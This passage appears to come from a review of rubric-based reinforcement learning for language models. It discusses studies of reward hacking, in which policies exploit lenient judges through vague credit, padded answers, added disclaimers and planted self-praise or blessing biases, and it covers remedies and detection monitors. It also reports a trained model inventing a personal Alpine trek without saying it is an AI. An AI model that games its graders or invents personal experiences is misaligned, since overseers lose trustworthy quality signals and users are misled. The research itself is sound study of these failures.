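Style is harder to divide into requirements. Huang and colleagues, at Ant Group and Zhejiang University, trained Rubicon-preview from Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples, using more than 10,000 rubrics written by people and models. They left out prompts on which the original model scored very high, because these offer little to learn, and those on which it scored very low, because these may be faulty.

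One of the rubrics describes a "plain narrative" style, with short, simple sentences, concrete detail and restrained emotion. It prioritizes writing that feels authentic over technical correctness. Asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it had no such experiences and turned the question back to the user, while Rubicon-preview described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps.

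The trek the model describes never happened, and none of the rubric's criteria requires the story to be true or the model to say that it is an AI. The answer also includes the line "My body was a symphony of ache", although the rubric warns against overly polished prose. Huang and colleagues offer the example as evidence of a more human style. It may be, but it also suggests how loosely a judge can apply a word like "authentic".

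Training for one quality also made models worse at others, which Huang and colleagues call a "seesaw effect". Training only on rubrics for creativity and empathy lowered scores by 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie, which both test whether a model follows constraints. Training only on rubrics for instruction following lowered scores on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. Huang and colleagues therefore trained on constraints first and open-ended writing second, but they do not claim that this solves the problem.

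The final model gained an average of 5.2 points across seven tests, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following. Its largest gain was 13.0 points, on a test of how well a model judges writing.

### Rubrics in a larger reward system

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on Ant Group's general-purpose Ling 2.0 models, describes a single reward system for code, mathematics and prose. For subjective tasks, a reward model uses structured rubrics to favour answers that read naturally and fit what the user wants. The system also runs code, applies fixed rules and evaluates images, and it can handle 40,000 reward requests at a time. Calculating rewards separately from the policy updates cut training time by up to 30%.

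This is evidence that a large developer has used rubrics in training, but not of how much they helped. When one model learns from several kinds of reward, its final scores don't show how much each one contributed. The experiments by Gunjal, Viswanathan and their colleagues are more informative about the effect of rubrics because they changed the reward and kept the rest of the training similar.

### Gains measured without rubrics

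A policy trained on rubrics ought to do better on a test scored with rubrics. The gain is more convincing if it also appears on tests scored by a program or an answer key, because a judge's habits can't affect those results. The table shows both kinds of measurement. The changes for Gunjal and colleagues are relative gains over the plain rating, while the others are point differences from the original model.

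| Study | When a model judges the answers | When a program or answer key decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | HealthBench: up to +31% | GPQA-Diamond: up to +7% |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | InfoBench: +6.0 | IFEval: +2.3 (loose), +0.1 (strict) |
| He and colleagues | AdvancedIF: +6.7; MultiChallenge: +2.9 | IFEval: +0.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | WritingBench: +4.5 | IFEval: −1.9; GPQA-Diamond: −2.7 |

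In every row, the gain is smaller or disappears in the last column, partly because the tests cover different tasks. Maverick already scored 89.9 on IFEval before the rubric training, which left little room to improve, and Huang and colleagues did not design their rubrics for science. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that the gains in the middle column are illusory.

MultiChallenge falls between the two kinds of evidence. It tests multi-turn conversations with rubrics that other researchers wrote, and o3-mini judged the answers, whereas a version of Maverick had judged the answers in training. The 2.9-point gain shows that the policy did not merely learn to satisfy one judge or one team's rubrics, though a model still graded its answers against a list of criteria.

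Gunjal and colleagues' result on GPQA-Diamond is the best sign here that rubric rewards can improve more than rubric scores. The questions have known answers, and the researchers tested each policy ten times, with the answer options in a different order each time. Repeating the test shows how much a policy's score varies between tests, but not how much results would vary between training runs. The training prompts also came from the same fields of science as the test, so the gain may not extend to other subjects.

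In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues built rubrics from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents and used them to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. The judge could consult supporting material that the policy never saw. The trained model earned 71.7% of the available reward on new rubrics and also improved on four math and science tests that did not come from those documents. These improvements are relative to the model before training, so another reward might have produced similar ones.

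Huang and colleagues say that their training preserved general ability, and the average score on five reasoning tests barely changed, from 73.8 to 73.4. But some individual scores changed more. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell by 4.3 points, while the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose by 4.2, which is little more than one extra problem on a 30-problem test.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar split in an independent test of Rubicon-preview. The model did better than its original version on several open-ended benchmarks, especially Arena-Hard, and worse on IFEval and IFBench, which a program can also check. Training the same original model with a hybrid reward improved its results on every benchmark in the study. The two trained models had different training data and settings, so this doesn't establish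 that the hybrid reward caused the difference.

These program-checked tests don't cover the answers for which developers most need rubrics. IFEval can check whether advice about a child's fever stays under 200 words, and GPQA-Diamond can check whether a model answers some chemistry questions correctly, but neither measures whether the advice would help the parent. To check that independently, doctors would need to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them or which criteria it was trained on.

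## When the rubric score rises and quality falls

Training on the fever rubric could lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises but quality doesn't. One possible cause is a *judge failure*. The judge might credit an answer with naming the warning signs when it says only "see a doctor if you are worried", and the policy would learn that this vague line is enough. Another is an *omission* from the rubric. The judge might correctly apply every criterion to an answer that gives the right dose, lists the signs and then recommends an ice bath, which no criterion forbids. A better judge would fix the judge failure but not the omission, which requires a better rubric.

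In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) aimed to measure the judge's errors separately from flaws in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific prompts with rubrics from RubricHub, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers again. If the panel applies the same criteria and rejects credit that the training judge gave, the judge is probably at fault. The rubric is probably at fault if the panel prefers a different answer when it no longer sees the rubric.

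### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel's majority on 92.1% of verdicts in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini matched it on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors gave credit where the panel did not. In science, these errors made up 19.8% of its verdicts, while another 4.4% denied credit that the panel gave.

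To see whether training makes use of such errors, Mahmoud and colleagues look at the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit 25 steps earlier. They define

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the fever judge newly credits an answer with the dose (10 points) and the warning signs (5 points). If the whole panel rejects only the warning signs, the rate is 5/15, or 33%. The definition is conservative because a credit counts as sound if even one panel member accepts it.

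| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A rising rate can mean more false credits or fewer real improvements left to credit. In medicine, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge, the reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 350, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the judge's reward ended at or near its highest. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern, with rates that started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

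On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell back to 0.277. With the strong judge it finished at 0.316. So training with the weak judge still left the model better than it started, and it lost about a fifth of its peak gain. (The paper puts the loss at 25%, but its own scores give 19%.)

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the answers. On HealthBench's hard prompts, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The replication is not fully independent, because most of the researchers on both papers work at Scale AI and both teams used RubricHub's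 rubrics.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, and their macro F1 was between 0.79 and 0.81. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the experts about as well, scoring 0.80. When it marks a criterion as met and the panel disagrees, there is no strong reason to trust the panel more, so some of the "exploitation" found under the strong judge may not be exploitation. The weak judge's figures are more reliable evidence of exploitation, because that judge agreed less with the experts (0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science).

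### Three types of judge error

For each of the 53,447 rejected credits, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence on why the training judge had failed, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types:

- *Partial credit for a compound criterion* (36.0%). The criterion requires a dose by weight and a daily maximum. The answer gives only the dose, and the judge credits it.
- *Treating the implicit as explicit* (34.6%). The criterion requires a warning against aspirin. The answer recommends paracetamol without mentioning aspirin, and the judge infers the warning.
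- *Imprecise matching* (29.4%). The criterion requires "a rash that does not fade when pressed". The answer mentions "a rash", and the judge accepts it.

Clearer wording should help most with compound criteria. In nearly all of those cases (32.9 of the 36.0 points), the judge checked one requirement and skipped another, which a rubric writer can prevent by splitting the criterion. A general instruction is not enough, since the judges' prompt already told them to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. The remaining cases are mostly failures to enforce a number, and wording such as "at least three signs" is hard to make clearer.

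Clearer wording could also stop the judge from giving credit for some points it infers. The rubric's author could write "explicitly warns against aspirin" and add a failing example that merely leaves aspirin out. In about half of these errors, the response omits a reason or qualification, such as why aspirin is dangerous, which could become a separate criterion. Imprecise matching is harder to prevent when the criterion is already exact, as the rash criterion is, although a failing example that mentions only "a rash" might make the judge compare more carefully.

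Mahmoud and colleagues found almost the same mix of errors with both judges and took this as a sign of fundamental limits in rubric judging. But both judges were given the same criteria and instructions, and they tested no rewording, so the wording could also have produced the pattern. The choice of judge still mattered, because with identical wording GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B.

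### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for omissions by comparing the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it compared the answers without them. The table gives the panel's average scores without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

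| Aspect | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more errors. A parent with a feverish child would have to find the dose in a text nearly three times as long.

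The judges that Mahmoud and colleagues call "rubric-free" had no prompt-specific rubrics, but they still scored five general aspects using written descriptions of the levels. They were also instructed to score an answer that lists many items with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalises the kind of answer that this training produced. Doctors comparing the same answers might care less about length, but the study doesn't include such a comparison.

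With the weak judge, the overall score fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong judge, it fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science. On HealthBench's prompts, it fell by only 0.24 points with the strong judge, and the panel's majority preferred the original model in about 57% of cases, excluding ties.

### Rewards for what an answer contains

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward too much and penalise too little. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge must check. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, held 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based criteria, which require it to avoid something or be free of errors, held 8.6%. The table shows how much of each kind the policy satisfied before and after training with the strong judge.

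| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

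The largest gain was in disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which a policy can add to almost any answer. Overall, the policy's satisfaction rate rose 14.9 points on presence-based criteria and fell 2.0 points on absence-based ones.

RubricHub omits negative weights by design, which accounts for some of the imbalance. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% presence-based and 22.5% absence-based, which may be one reason quality fell less on its prompts.

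A presence-based criterion can still check accuracy, for example by specifying the dose an answer must give. But it can't penalise errors elsewhere in the answer, whereas an MQM annotator deducts points for every error, foreseen or not. If 5% of a model's statements are false, an answer with 10 statements contains 0.5 errors on average and an answer with 30 contains 1.5. Under a presence-based rubric, the extra statements can raise the longer answer's score but can't lower it.

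The measurements fit this account. As a policy satisfied more presence-based criteria, its answers contained more claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed (−0.01). The longer answers had more errors because they made more claims.

These correlations compare answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, so differences in difficulty between prompts can't explain them. But any two quantities that grow during training will correlate. Mahmoud and colleagues make no causal claim, and they trained only one policy in each setting. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same prompts, with more weight on absence-based criteria in one copy's rubrics.

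### Biases planted in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known one. In their environment, CHERRL, the policy receives

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing or praise for the answer itself. Because the researchers recorded the rubric score separately, they could see when the policy began to chase the bonus instead.

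They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The table lists those runs by the step at which the bonus had visibly separated the two scores and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio before hacking | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
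| HealthBench | certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in the successful ones. A policy tends to discover a bias sooner when the feature already accompanies good answers, perhaps because training reinforces both together. For example, if good fever answers often end with "I hope she feels better soon", a policy can easily discover a judge's bias toward kind wishes. There were only six runs, but the order held when Wang and colleagues varied the size of the bonus in representative runs.

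Most of the features spread quickly once discovered, but the format did not. It was also the hardest to produce. When Wang and colleagues directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

The planted biases made the model worse. Training without one raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A general benchmark could miss this. Of the models trained on VerInstruct, the one trained with the self-praise bonus scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained without it (10.5 against 8.5), possibly because the Arena-Hard judge also gives higher scores to self-praise.

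A bonus of 0.5 for a single feature is cruder than a real judge's biases. The experiment shows that a policy can find such a bias and that the bias causes the harm, but not how often this happens with ordinary judges. The "clean" rubric score also comes from a language model.

### Stronger judges and random omission

Using a stronger judge is the best-supported remedy for judge failure. It kept the exploitation rate low and steady, raised the final HealthBench score and reduced the loss of overall quality in both fields. The obstacle is cost, as Yang and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 20 times the price of GPT-4o-mini.

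Yang and colleagues kept the cheap judge and made the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random share of a prompt's criteria at each training step but always keeps at least three. The judge scores all answers to the prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A stock phrase that gets undeserved credit on one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is left out.

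On average, dropout doesn't change which answers the reward favours. If each criterion has a probability f of being left out, an answer's lead over its group shrinks by a factor of 1 − f, which GRPO cancels when it rescales the rewards. What dropout adds is noise in that lead, with a variance of

f(1 − f) × Σ w²δ²

where w is a criterion's weight and δ is how far the answer's verdict on it lies from the group's average. An answer that owes its lead to one 10-point criterion gets twice as much of this variance as an answer with the same lead from two 5-point criteria (10² against 5² + 5²). Training should therefore learn single-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation.

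The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, at their peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it, and it made little difference to the best score. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none. Each condition had one run, so the one-point and two-point differences in medicine could be chance. The gains of 6 and 7 points in science are more convincing.

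The method works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria reward clear organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and leaving them out as a block raises this to 50%, and it further improved the late scores at every model size.

POW3R takes the opposite approach and puts more weight on the criteria that best separate the current answers. It scored 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard late in training, which was worse than using no remedy. The policy may be learning to game those same criteria. DR Tulu chooses its active criteria by a similar rule, but it also writes new ones as the policy changes, so this result may not apply to it.

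Yang and colleagues compare two rubric-based scores, so their experiment measures judge failure and reveals little about criteria missing from the rubrics. Randomly removing criteria could hardly fix those omissions.

### Adding what the rubric lacks

There is little good evidence that *negative criteria* help, though they are the obvious remedy for a rubric that rewards only what an answer includes. Mahmoud and colleagues propose them as a next step but do not test them. Negative weights lowered the score in RubricHub, and removing the pitfall criteria made no difference in Rubrics as Rewards. A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" would not require the rubric's author to foresee each fault, but only a judge that knows the subject can apply it. Online elicitation instead takes new criteria from the policy's own answers.

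Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric mostly needs to be right about the best answers. Their starting point is a standard result for training with a penalty on drifting from the original model:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the original model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top tenth of its answers come to make up about 63% of what the trained model writes. A rubric that misranks these top answers therefore trains the model toward the wrong answers, while errors in ranking poor answers do little harm because the trained model rarely writes them. The proof assumes that the rubric score depends only on an answer's true quality, so it doesn't cover features such as length that can raise the score by themselves.

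In their method, GPT-4.1 drafts a rubric, which a judge uses to score a pool of answers from strong models. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers, adds or refines criteria to tell them apart, and repeats the cycle. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The table shows the results in medicine, where "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last row uses a wider range of models. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, and accuracy is how often the rubric picked the better of two strong answers.

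| Rubric refined on | Win rate | HealthBench | Accuracy on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first draft) | 21.7% | 30.0 | 40.3% |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1 | 42.2% |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5% | 31.6 | 45.8% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 33.5 | 49.2% |
| Four pairs of great, varied answers | 34.4% | 35.1 | 47.9% |

Ties count as errors, so an accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. In longer runs, policies trained on first-draft rubrics peaked early and declined fast, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held up much longer before declining. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the policy may have learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench gain is somewhat reassuring because physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria.

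Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for omissions on purpose. Their method, RubricArmor, runs up to seven rounds of attack and repair before training begins:

1. An attacker model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect.
2. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms the defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
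4. The judge checks that the answer now loses marks, and a reviewer model checks that the revision has kept the other valid criteria.

In one example, the rubric required only that an answer name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. In another, a wrong definition of convergence satisfied a loosely worded criterion. The tenfold overdose that satisfies criterion A of the fever rubric is the kind of answer the attacker should produce.

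The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers in 77.1% of cases, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the first drafts and 74.0% for the method of Zhang and colleagues. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the faulty answers. The number of criteria barely grew, so the gain did not come from longer rubrics.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. Its lead was sometimes tiny, as with Qwen3-4B, where its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 42.4%, against 42.2% for the next best method. The researchers call these results "indirect evidence" against reward hacking, which is fair because they report final scores and not whether quality held up as training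 continued.

Each repair also covers only the defects the attacker has found. A criterion that checks the continent won't catch an answer that gets the population of Paris wrong. If the quality judge can't identify the right dose of paracetamol, it can't confirm the overdose as a defect, and it may change a rubric that was correct.

### Knowing when to stop

In the dropout experiment, the policy trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5 on ResearchQA, while the policy with the best dropout setting averaged 57.4 late in training. Stopping at the peak would have helped more than dropout did. Developers can't identify the peak from the training reward, because the reward keeps rising. They could have a strong judge regrade a sample of answers at intervals, as both teams at Scale AI did, but this adds to the cost.

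Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

Both averages are per token (a word or part of a word). The gap is normally negative. As it approaches 0, the policy without the criteria writes more like one that has been given them.

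In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the reward based on the panel's verdicts (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and their peaks were within 100 steps of each other. Across three sizes of policy trained with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 percentage points of that reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training reward's peak. The benefit was small because the decline in these runs was mild.

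Wang and colleagues instead tried to use training logs to find when hacking began. Their detection agent, a language model with tools for comparing early and late answers, has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards but not the planted bonus. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six. The comparison includes only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

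The agent could in principle notice a fault that the rubric omits. The self-internalization gap can't reveal such a fault, because it measures only how far the policy has absorbed the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until near the end of training. A developer who relied on it would have kept the trained model, even though the panel, judging without the rubrics, preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.
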